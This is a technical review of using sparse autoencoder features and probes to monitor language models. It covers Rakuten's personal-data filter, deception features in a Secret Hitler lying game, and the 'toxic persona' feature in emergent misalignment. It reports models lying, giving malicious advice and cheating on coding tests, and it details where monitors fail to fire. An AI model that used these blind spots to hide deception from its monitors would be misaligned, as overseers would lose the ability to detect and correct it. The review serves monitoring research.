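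The choice then depends largely on compute. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but once it exists, a pooled probe can use activations the model has already computed. Prompted probing requires the model to process the passage again. If the question comes after the passage, one pass over the passage can serve every category, and only the short questions need separate processing. Putting the question before the passage worked slightly better but requires a full pass for each category. Dense classifiers can also run with little extra compute. In later work on reusing a model's own computations, Anthropic found a method that added about one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%. Anthropic warned that the result still needed testing against attackers who adapt to the classifier.

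Asking the model for a yes or no, without a probe, was a good baseline, but the probes did better with enough training data, especially at detecting false answers. Adding worked examples to the question didn't help and often made moderation worse.

Prompted probing is vulnerable to deception because a model could recognise the monitoring question and change what it computes to hide its conduct. A pooled probe adds no question, so it can't trigger this response. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of the problem, but they did not test models with a strong incentive to hide something.

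### Conflicting results on new languages

Tillman and Mossing tested how well probes for harassment and violence transfer to unfamiliar data. They tested each concept on two shifts, between English and other languages and between single messages and conversations, for four cases in total. In two of them, the pooled SAE probe did worse on the new data than a plain last-token probe that had performed equally well on familiar data. Prompted probing matched or beat the plain probe in all four. The SAE probe did worse mainly when the language changed, and the methods performed more similarly when the format changed.

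This seems to contradict the Anthropic result, in which features had their biggest advantage on translated prompts. Several differences could explain it:

- Anthropic's SAE had seen a great deal of biology text, and up to 90% of the training data for the SAE in this test concerned biology. OpenAI's SAE had no extra training on harassment or violence.
- Anthropic translated or encoded an existing set of prompts, so the content stayed the same. OpenAI's non-English passages were separate texts and may have differed in subject or style as well.
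- According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic's dense probe used max-pooled raw activations, which may have been a weak baseline. OpenAI's used the last token.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Pooling can't help if a feature responds only to English words, as with the "living room" feature that didn't activate on French, because a feature that is zero on every token also has a maximum of zero. Training an SAE on more text about the harm, in more languages, might give it features that respond to the meaning. For now, an operator can't assume that pooled features will work in a language missing from the probe's training examples.

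### Tasks that pooling helps and tasks that it harms

The full results of Kantamneni and colleagues show how much the benefit of pooling depends on the task. They list scores for 46 tasks with the same SAE, once with features from the last token and once with max-pooled features. Pooling raised the AUROC on 21 tasks, lowered it on 20 and left it unchanged on five. Some of the larger differences were these:

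| Task | Dense probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 |
| Headline about Iran | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.998 |
| Named person is a journalist | 0.961 | 0.939 | 0.875 |
| One sentence neither implies nor contradicts another | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 |

Hate speech can appear anywhere in a message, and nothing in particular leads the model to summarise it at the end, so it makes sense that pooling helps detect it. Pooling is less suited to judging how two sentences relate, because that depends on the content of each and pooling merges their features into one list. Some safety tasks also depend on how separate passages relate. A promise in one message and a contradictory action in a later one may be deceptive only as a pair, and a pooled list doesn't preserve their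 order.

Taking the maximum is also not always the best way to pool. It beat averaging on 39 of the same 46 tasks and lost on one. But *AbsTopK* (2025) found averaging slightly better across 35 other tasks, such as identifying professions and programming languages. That study cut its texts to 128 tokens, and averaging dilutes a short signal much less at that length than in a long text.

### False alarms on very long texts

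Every additional token gives a feature another chance to fire by mistake. Suppose each token of a harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing a pooled score over the threshold, independently of the others. A 500-token text would then cause a false alarm 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token text about 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues saw this effect in their MultiMax probes for cyberattack requests, which they had trained only on short inputs. One version falsely flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 7.8% of harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. It missed 0.4% of the attacks in similarly long inputs. A version with 20 directions missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. A probe that instead averaged all the tokens with learned weights flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks.

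The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short harmful passage can still produce a high score. The probe caught nearly all the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours the highest-scoring windows, so that more than one window can influence the result.

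The same problem should affect pooled SAE probes, which take a maximum for each of up to a thousand features. Tillman and Mossing's moderation passages were typically a few hundred tokens long, so their results don't show how many false alarms such a probe would raise on a long document. An operator would need to set the threshold using harmless texts similar in length to those the service receives.

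## Personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents

Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company, uses an SAE probe to screen users' messages to its AI agents for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The probe is not meant to identify harmful requests. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the screening is meant to keep personal data from reaching the outside companies whose models Rakuten uses.

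Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the system with Rakuten, and the published results come from Goodfire itself. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written with Rakuten staff, reports that SAE probes transferred from synthetic training data to real messages much better than probes on raw activations. The comparisons on harmful intent and on the 113 tasks had the opposite result. Rakuten's own statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes, only in general terms, guardrails that remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of AI models.

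### A label for every token

The probe uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that runs alongside the model that answers the user and processes the same messages. An operator can therefore use this method even when the main model belongs to another company and the operator can't access its activations.

Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in the activation, on layer 12 activations from English and Japanese web text. A classifier then uses the features active on each token to label the token as a personal name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. Rakuten needed a label for every token so it could cut out an address and keep the rest of the message. The system processes messages in pieces of at most 128 tokens, partly because activations grow larger over long texts, which can disrupt a probe.

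All the training examples were synthetic, because real ones would have contained customers' personal data. Goodfire also had no access to Rakuten's real messages while building the probes, so it could not know how they would differ. It tested the probes on three sets:

- synthetic messages of the same kind as the training data
- a mix of those and other synthetic messages made to resemble real ones in format and in how often each class occurs
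- real messages from Rakuten, which varied more in format and length

The researchers measured recall on whole items, such as a full address, in two ways. An exact match requires the probe to mark precisely the right tokens. A partial match requires it to mark at least half of the item's tokens as personal data of any class. A probe that marks seven tokens of a ten-token address gets a partial match, but a filter using it would still let three tokens through.

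### Recall on real messages

| Detector | Input | Recall on real messages, compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probe (random forest) | SAE features | – |
| Attention probe | SAE features | Lower |
| Attention probe | Raw activations | Lower |
| Activation probe (XGBoost) | Raw activations | Lower |
| Activation probe (random forest) | Raw activations | Lower |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Text | Equal on exact match, higher on partial match |

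The SAE probe lost less recall than the others when tested on real messages instead of synthetic ones. The two plain activation probes lost the most. The attention probes, which use learned weights to combine information from several tokens, lost less than the plain probes but still did worse than the SAE probe, even after Goodfire tried many settings and several variants.

A detector can achieve high recall by flagging too much, and Goodfire did not hold the false-positive rate fixed. Goodfire emphasised recall because a missed item leaks private data. The tests also came before deployment, so they show how the probe did on a sample of real messages, not how it has performed since.

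In Goodfire's tests on data like the training set, SAE probes outperformed activation probes on Japanese and on mixed Japanese and English, but not on English alone. The comparison between languages is rough because the Japanese test used a different SAE and the chat version of Llama.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

Goodfire also asked Llama 3.1 8B directly to find the personal data. Its answers had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model's activations. The text of the post doesn't link these scores to any of the three test sets, so the 96% may not be for real messages.

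An F1 score of 96% sets a lower limit on recall. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the score covers all items together, recall must be at least $0.96/1.04$, or about 92%, because precision can't exceed 1. Even with 96% recall, a probe that misses items independently would miss at least one in about 18% of messages containing five items.

The increase from 51% to 96% is good evidence for training a probe instead of prompting the same small model, but not for using SAEs in particular, since a dense probe also has access to the activations. The cost savings aren't evidence for SAEs either. Goodfire calculates that its probe was 10 times cheaper than prompting GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy, but it attributes the savings to the small model, which SAE and dense probes both use.

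Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, on the same task. It was the strongest competitor, equalling the SAE probe on exact matches and beating it on partial ones. Partial matches arguably matter more for privacy, because an item that fails the partial test has more than half of its tokens unmarked, so most of it leaks. An item can fail the exact test just because the probe marked one extra harmless token.

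Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes are easier to extend. A company that already runs Llama beside its main model can add a probe for another kind of content at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing probes. With fine-tuning, the company must either train the model further, which may harm its performance on the old task, or run a second model beside it.

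For personal data alone, ready-made models have become easier to get since Goodfire's comparison. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal data. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a filter that runs in a web browser and uses fixed rules for identity numbers and a small language model for names and street addresses.

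### How much the classifier mattered

Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on both SAE features and raw activations, and kept the best classifier for each. A random forest trains many decision trees on different random samples of the examples and combines their votes. XGBoost is a form of gradient-boosted trees. The random forest worked best on SAE features and XGBoost worked best on raw activations, so the main comparison changed both the input and the classifier.

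Goodfire also trained a random forest on raw activations. The SAE probe outperformed it too, so the difference in classifier can't explain the SAE probe's whole lead.

But decision trees suit sparse features, so using the same classifier does not make the comparison neutral. Each step in a tree usually tests a single input. Suppose a token belongs to a name whenever the sum of two entries of the activation exceeds 1. A tree trained on the raw activation has to approximate that rule with many tests of single entries, and a real concept may involve thousands of entries. If the SAE has a feature that measures the sum, one test is enough. Logistic regression can use the sum directly, but Goodfire reports no result for it on real messages.

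The attention probes suggest that this mattered. Their final step is a linear classifier, which can use any direction in the activation, and with raw activations they did better on real messages than the tree-based probes. With SAE features, the attention probe did worse than the random forest. The two kinds of probe also differed in other ways, such as their access to neighbouring tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trees. It does show that SAE features alone weren't enough to produce the best result. Goodfire's finding applies to one pairing of features and classifier, and doesn't show how a well-tuned dense linear probe would have done.

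### Whether a smaller dictionary transfers better

The researchers were surprised that the SAE probes won and offer several possible reasons. The one with the most practical consequence is that their SAE's dictionary had only eight features for every entry of the activation, while they say 32 was usual in earlier work. They expect larger dictionaries to cause more feature splitting, and therefore worse transfer when a probe has few training examples.

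Splitting could also explain why k-sparse probes did worse on new jailbreaks, and the mechanism would be the same here. If a large dictionary has a separate feature for addresses typed without a postcode, and the synthetic data contain no such addresses, the classifier never learns to use that feature. A small dictionary with one feature for all addresses would avoid the problem.

Other studies support parts of this argument. *SAEBench* found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features in every design it tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that feature splitting contributed to the poor transfer of their answerability features. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared ratios of 8, 16 and 32 in SAEs for a model that outlines structures in medical images. The larger dictionaries split features more and had more features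 that never fired, while the smallest had features that were too broad and harder to interpret. A ratio of 16 worked best.

None of this tests whether a smaller dictionary makes a probe transfer better, and that explanation doesn't fit some of Goodfire's results. The SAE probe outperformed the activation probe in Japanese even though the Japanese SAE had a ratio of 32. That test used familiar data, so it doesn't contradict the claim about transfer, but it shows that SAE probes could outperform activation probes without a small dictionary. The mixed-language SAE probe also did best on familiar data, where poor transfer can't explain the other probes' lower performance.

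It is also debatable whether 32,768 features is a small number. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares a dictionary of that size for Llama 3.1 8B with one of 16,384 for Gemma 2 9B. It treats the Llama dictionary as the large one and suggests splitting as a reason that dictionary's features scored lower on the paper's tests. A small dictionary clearly isn't sufficient, since Delisle and Tan's SAEs had a ratio of only four and their probes still did worse than dense ones.

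The direct test would be to train SAEs with ratios of 8 and 32 on the same layer and text, fit the same classifier to each, and compare how much recall they lose on real messages. Goodfire reports no such experiment, so dictionary size remains a plausible but unconfirmed contributor to the lost recall. An operator therefore has reason to try more than one size before choosing an SAE.

### Language, noisy labels and the task itself

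Goodfire also suggests that its shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. A larger shift could explain why the detectors' scores spread apart, but not why the SAE probe scored highest. Its lead on familiar data again needs another explanation.

Language fits that pattern better, because Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support Japanese and the SAE probe was ahead wherever the data included Japanese. Perhaps the SAE's training on Japanese web text gave it usable features for a language in which the raw activations are harder to classify. Tillman and Mossing found that their SAE probe did worse when the language changed, but they tested it on languages that were not in its training data, whereas Goodfire trained its probe on data that included Japanese.

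Goodfire also differed from earlier work by classifying tokens instead of whole texts. *Speculative Probing* (2026) shows how much this can matter for personal data. The researchers inserted passages with personal data into half of a set of long documents and trained detectors on the activations of Qwen3.5 9B. A small neural network that received one pooled vector per document classified 72% of the documents correctly, where guessing would give 50%. MultiMax, the design that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini, classified all of them correctly. But MultiMax doesn't require an SAE, and Goodfire's dense probes also scored every token, so the benefit of locating the data precisely isn't by itself a reason to prefer SAE features.

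In a February 2026 Latent Space interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said she thought noise in the data was also a large part of why the SAE probes worked well for Rakuten. An SAE learns its features without labels, so label errors can't distort those features.

Goodfire tested this by changing the labels on between 1% and 50% of the training data. SAE probes generally outperformed activation probes, even on English. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they flipped yes-or-no labels, while Goodfire only swapped one class of personal data for another, for example by labelling a phone number as an address. A filter that removes all four classes would remove the phone number either way. The result therefore shows that SAE probes were better at distinguishing the classes, but it is weaker evidence about whether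 they would find more personal data when the labels are wrong.

### How far the result extends to safety monitors

Rakuten's deployment is good evidence that a classifier trained on many SAE features can work as a production monitor, but it does not test an alarm built on a single feature. Goodfire does not report a score for the best single feature in any class, or how many features the random forest relied on, though it says early checks found those features very interpretable. A random forest can also combine features, so it might treat a run of digits as a phone number only when another feature indicates contact details. An alarm on a digits feature alone could not do this.

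Personal data is also easier to monitor for than harmful intent in some respects. Whether a token belongs to an email address depends mostly on the token and its neighbours, whereas the same dangerous words can appear in a harmful request and in a request to count them. People who type their address into a chat usually aren't trying to hide it from a filter, so the test included nothing like a jailbreak. A false alarm also does less harm, because the filter removes a few harmless words instead of blocking a request or sending it to a reviewer.

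In the same interview, Deng said that Goodfire had first tried SAE probes for hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, and that in many cases probes on raw activations seemed to perform better. When the training data were good, SAE probes did not show the advantage they had at Rakuten. Goodfire has since explored alternatives to SAEs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a model's individual neurons are sparse and predictable enough to interpret directly, without first learning a separate dictionary of features.

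## Features labelled deception or misalignment: when they fire and when they do not

Rakuten's probe learned from labelled examples which features to use. An operator trying to catch a deceptive model may have no such examples, and the obvious shortcut is to search the dictionary for a feature labelled "deception" and raise an alert when it fires. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *The Secret Agenda*, where they put models in a game that rewards lying and checked whether features with such labels fired. Most did not. Earlier that year, however, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had found a single feature that tracked a much broader kind of misconduct. They chose it by how its activity changed in misbehaving models, and only then worked out what it represented.

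### How features get their labels

A language model usually writes a feature's label from the passages that activate the feature most, so the label doesn't reflect passages where the feature should have fired but didn't.

A feature's label also depends on the kind of text used to interpret it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a GPT-4o feature that GPT-5 interpreted as "instructional explanatory content" after reading web documents. In conversations, the same feature was most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. This and other evidence led OpenAI to call it the "assistant persona" feature. Someone searching the automatic labels for features related to the model's own character would have missed it.

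Deception is especially hard to detect because a feature that responds to text about lying may not fire when the model itself lies. Features with this label probably fire on stories, news reports and accusations in which someone describes a lie. A successful lie contains no such description. For example, "I am a Liberal" reads the same whether or not it is true.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the party game Secret Hitler. Three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is the Fascist Leader, who wins immediately if the others elect them president. The model plays the Leader. It receives a transcript of five invented rounds and is a candidate in the sixth, where two players demand to know which side it is on. A rule forbids lying in speeches, but according to the prompt, nobody enforces it and the new president can pardon offenders. The model writes its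 speech, and a claim to be a Liberal counts as a lie.

All 38 models lied at least once, though even a model that lies in 10% of games has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 30 games. Models played between 2 and 30 games each, and the researchers lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten games, whereas GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every game. Removing the politics made little difference, since all six models tested on a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

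The researchers prompted the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and they acknowledge that they therefore can't draw conclusions about spontaneous deception. A model that follows instructions to play a villain may represent its speech as part of a game and not as an attempt to deceive anyone, so a deception feature that doesn't fire here might still fire when the model lies to a real user.

### Four silent features and one that fired

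To find candidate alarms, the researchers searched the labels of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found were inactive in most of Gemma 2's lies. Their labels were "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The four features were also mostly inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its manager.

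The paper gives no firing rates for these features, so "most" could mean 60% of the lies or 95%. It also doesn't report what the features did when a model answered honestly. The game is about hidden loyalties, so the secrecy feature may respond to the rules and fire just as strongly when the Leader confesses. An alarm based on that feature could then catch every lie and still be useless, because it would also flag honest answers. It is not very surprising that some of the other features didn't fire, since misinformation in the news has little to do with a party game.

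### Turning the features up and down

The researchers also tried to stop the model from lying in the snail-and-slug version. Using Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment, one setting at a time. Turning a deception feature fully down did not make the model honest. It lied with the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature at both its lowest and highest settings. Turning down features for bananas did keep the model from mentioning bananas, as expected.

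There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. A feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. The second exception suggests that some labels were wrong or incomplete, because a feature labelled as grammatical affected honesty more than the features labelled for deception did.

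These results are weak evidence about whether the features would work as alarms. Steering tests whether a feature can change the model's behaviour, but an alarm only needs the feature to fire when the model lies, even if the feature doesn't cause the lie. If the deception features were already inactive, that would also explain why turning them down changed nothing.

### The insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a second test that didn't rely on feature labels. They wrote 149 prompts that invited Llama 70B to trade on inside information and sorted its responses into three groups, depending on whether it executed the trade, found the trade without executing it, or did anything else, which they counted as a refusal. They then compared each SAE feature's average activity when the model executed the trade with its average when the model refused. The groups were visibly distinct in heatmaps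 of the features with the largest differences and in a two-dimensional plot of the activations.

This suggests that several features together may carry information that the labelled ones lack, but it doesn't show that they would work as a detector. The study reports no AUROC, no recall and no test on prompts outside the 149. Selecting features by their differences and then displaying those differences almost guarantees a striking heatmap. If the roughly 65,000 features varied independently, randomly assigned groups would still yield about 65 features with differences so large that each had a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance.

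In the smaller of the two SAEs, the features that differed most concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features indicate trading, which the first group did. None indicates dishonesty, and executing an illegal trade is different from lying about it.

The study used SAEs for both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it describes the responses of only the larger one. If the researchers grouped the smaller model's activations by the larger model's responses, the separation in the smaller model would have to come from differences in the text rather than from its own decision to trade. The study also didn't include a dense probe for comparison, so the test can't show whether SAE features were any better than the raw activations.

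### Why the labelled features may have been silent

The silence of the deception features has several possible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of results. Suppose researchers had a large set of honest and dishonest speeches, trained each detector on part of it and tested it on the rest:

| Explanation | Best single feature in the dictionary | Probe on many features | Dense linear probe |
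|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong or too narrow | Works | Works | Works |
| The concept is spread over many features | Fails | Works | Usually works |
| The SAE lacks the necessary features | Fails | Fails | Works |
| No single direction carries the information, and the SAE has no features for it | Fails | Fails | Fails |

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested only features they had chosen by label, so their results are consistent with every row of the table. The researchers suggest that either the labels are inadequate or the lie emerges from distributed computations. The confession produced by the grammar feature slightly favours the first explanation, and the insider-trading plots at best hint at the second. The study shows that searching feature labels for the word "deception" is an unreliable way to choose an alarm feature.

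A better test would use the same words in both classes. If the researchers had also assigned the model to the Liberals, "I am a Liberal" would have been true in some games and false in others. Even then, a probe could succeed by detecting the role assigned in the prompt rather than any intention to deceive. Studies that train probes on labelled lies have the same problem.

### A feature for a toxic persona

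The strongest evidence for single features comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

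To find out what had changed, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations recorded from GPT-4o before its chat training. They ran 44 open-ended prompts through the model before and after the harmful training and ranked the features by the increase in their average activity. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest had ranked tenth for increased activity. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and increasing its activity made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

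The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, though this wasn't a fully independent test because the researchers had used nine misaligned models to rank the features. When they mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activity rose clearly with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which also scored zero on the misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

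In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data increased the activation of features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal.

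The OpenAI researchers also tested the toxic persona feature on individual texts, which is closer to how a monitor would use it. They used the feature's peak activity to detect jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a transgressive character. The AUROC was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak. The second figure is probably more informative, because jailbreaks tend to be much longer than ordinary instructions, and length alone can raise the peak. Neither figure guarantees good recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The feature also responds less to jailbreaks that pose as historical research or fiction, so a monitor that relied on it would be more likely to miss them.

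### What the persona feature misses

One feature does not capture all of emergent misalignment. Eight of the other nine features related to sarcasm, mockery, understatement or fiction, and the combination that became more active depended on the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice made two sarcasm features more active, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to do the same for an understatement feature.

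Deception also involved different features. The models trained to cheat were more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they didn't have. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature did not increase this behaviour, but steering it with a feature that fires on conversations in which one character deceives another did. That feature was the second most effective of those tested. This is some evidence against dismissing deception features altogether. The researchers found the feature among the 100 most active after the training and tested it by steering, so the share of actual lies it fires on is unknown.

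The toxic persona feature also did not fire in some models that gave bad answers. After training on certain human-written datasets, GPT-4o produced responses that the grader rated as misaligned, many of them nearly incoherent. The researchers think this is a separate phenomenon, but an operator relying on the feature would still have received no warning.

Misalignment can also show up as a drop in a feature's activity. In its follow-up, OpenAI looked at the features that dropped most after training on bad advice. The assistant persona feature dropped furthest, and restoring it left misaligned and incoherent answers each below 1% in every misaligned model. Suppressing the best of these protective features in a normal model only weakly tended to make it misaligned. A monitor that checks only for rises in bad features misses these drops, and detecting them requires a record of each feature's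 normal activity.

### Why a persona suits one feature better than a lie

A persona affects a model's answers to many questions, so a detector can average a feature's activation across those answers. Suppose harmful training raises the activation by half a standard deviation on each prompt, with independent, normally distributed noise. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector using one prompt catches the change about 3% of the time. Averaging over 44 prompts raises this to about 84%, because it divides the noise by $\sqrt{44}$, or about 6.6. A lie may take up only one sentence between two honest ones, so the detector has much less to average.

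The OpenAI researchers did not always need this advantage. For the features that steered misalignment best, average activity on a single prompt accurately distinguished the models. But they were still comparing different models on the same prompt, which removes most of the variation due to topic. A monitor on a live conversation has no answer from an honest model to the same prompt for comparison, so it has to distinguish high activity caused by the model's conduct from high activity caused by the topic, such as when a user is writing a crime novel.

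Training also seems to act on the persona feature directly. Steering the original model with this feature made all the bad-advice datasets easier for it to predict and almost all the good-advice datasets harder. A small increase in the feature therefore reduces the training error on bad advice. There is no reason to expect an ordinary lie, from a model that has had no further training, to depend on one feature in the same way.

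The researchers describe their case as fairly easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and the harmful training was short and narrow. They also ranked the features without the 44 test prompts, using only activity on the training data. In that ranking, the toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A reviewer who read the top 100 would have seen all four, but would have had to recognise them as warnings among many harmless changes.

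### A close match that never fires

Another way to choose a feature to monitor is to find the concept's direction with a probe and take the feature whose direction is most similar. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether features matched by direction always fire on their concepts, using a tiny artificial model that represented 22 known concepts in eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, every concept had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of these 22 features never fired in 500 examples of their concept, although their similarity was above 0.999.

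The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 77% for a badly trained SAE, based on a first run in which 17 of 22 features never fired. Only about a tenth of the concepts had a match of 0.90 or better in that SAE, so most of the 17 were poor matches. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of 18 good matches (17%) never fired, which is a fairer estimate of how often a close match fails.

The near-perfect failures have a simple geometric cause. A model short of space can represent two concepts that rarely occur together by opposite directions, $u$ and $-u$. Suppose an SAE feature has $u$ as both its encoder and its decoder direction, with $u$ of length 1. Its activity on the two concepts is

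$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot u) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot(-u)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$$

The usual matching score ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so the feature counts as a perfect match for both concepts. Every silent match in the rerun came from an opposite pair like this. An operator can avoid such matches by accepting only positive similarities, though the SAE may then have no good feature for the second concept. Unlike feature absorption, this failure does not require one concept to be more general than another.

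The same feature can still steer the second concept, because adding $-u$ to the activation makes that concept stronger. In Bal's experiment, features that were useless for monitoring in this way were among the most precise for steering. A feature can therefore pass a steering test even if an alarm based on it would not fire.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven features never fired. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate of matched features that never fire from under 1% to 58%. One feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a concept's closest feature may have little to do with it.

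Bal advises operators never to base an automatic action directly on a feature's raw activity or its absence, and to use features only to select cases for closer review. The toy results can't show how often real alarms fail, but the advice about absence also follows from the absorption studies and from the features that did not fire in the Secret Agenda game. The check Bal suggests that takes the least effort is to run the SAE on examples that contain the concept and count how often the feature fires.

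### A truth probe broken down into features

A working probe can show which features carry a concept. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a dense linear probe for truth in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to give incorrect answers to questions about factual statements. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. It detected whether the statement was true, so it could not on its own reveal whether the model's answer was a lie.

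The researchers ranked the features of a Gemma Scope SAE by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features and measured how often the model's answer changed and how far the probe's reading moved.

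| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe had a fairly small effect on the answers, partly because alignment does not reflect how strongly a feature fires. The set chosen by both alignment and activity moved the probe's reading most and changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. This suggests that a small group of the more than 16,000 features carries much of the truth signal the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues studied only one layer of one model and did not test how well any one of these features detects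 truth.

Removing the features did not make the model more honest either. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influenced which word the model chose, regardless of which answer was correct.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two entries of an activation always have the same value, but the model's output depends only on the second. A detector on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that entry has no effect. Data from ordinary prompts can't reveal this, because the two entries never differ in that data. In four pairs of models and SAEs, linear probes correctly predicted the direction of a feature's effect in only 17% to 35% of cases where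 removing the feature had any effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes, were correct in 91% to 97%.

To find candidates, OpenAI has also estimated features' effects on a model's output by comparing 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. For an alarm, though, the first entry in the example works as well as the second as long as the two stay equal. They may stop being equal in new conditions, such as after further training or under an attack designed to separate them.

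The low agreement for probes in Guo and colleagues' tests is partly due to the probe using only the last token. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for 29% to 37% of the selected features, even though the gradients predicted a noticeable one. Almost none of those features fired at the last token. A monitor that checks only the last token would also miss them.

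## Nonlinear probes for harmful text

So far, single features have fallen short of the dense linear probe. But that probe also uses only one direction, so it could miss harm that depends on how two things combine. On the DeepMind team's harmful requests, the dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on new jailbreaks, which left almost no room for improvement. Other collections of harmful prompts are harder. If a nonlinear probe did clearly better on those, it would show that some harm is spread in a way no single direction can capture.

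### Harm that appears only in a combination

Suppose a model recommends doses of a medicine for a serious illness. One direction in its activations, with reading $x$, distinguishes adult patients from children. Another, with reading $y$, distinguishes adult doses from children's doses. The advice is harmful when patient and dose don't match, because a child gets an overdose or an adult goes untreated. All four combinations of patient and dose are equally common.

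| Patient | Dose | $x$ | $y$ | $-xy$ | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult's | 1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Child | Child's | −1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Adult | Child's | 1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Child | Adult's | −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

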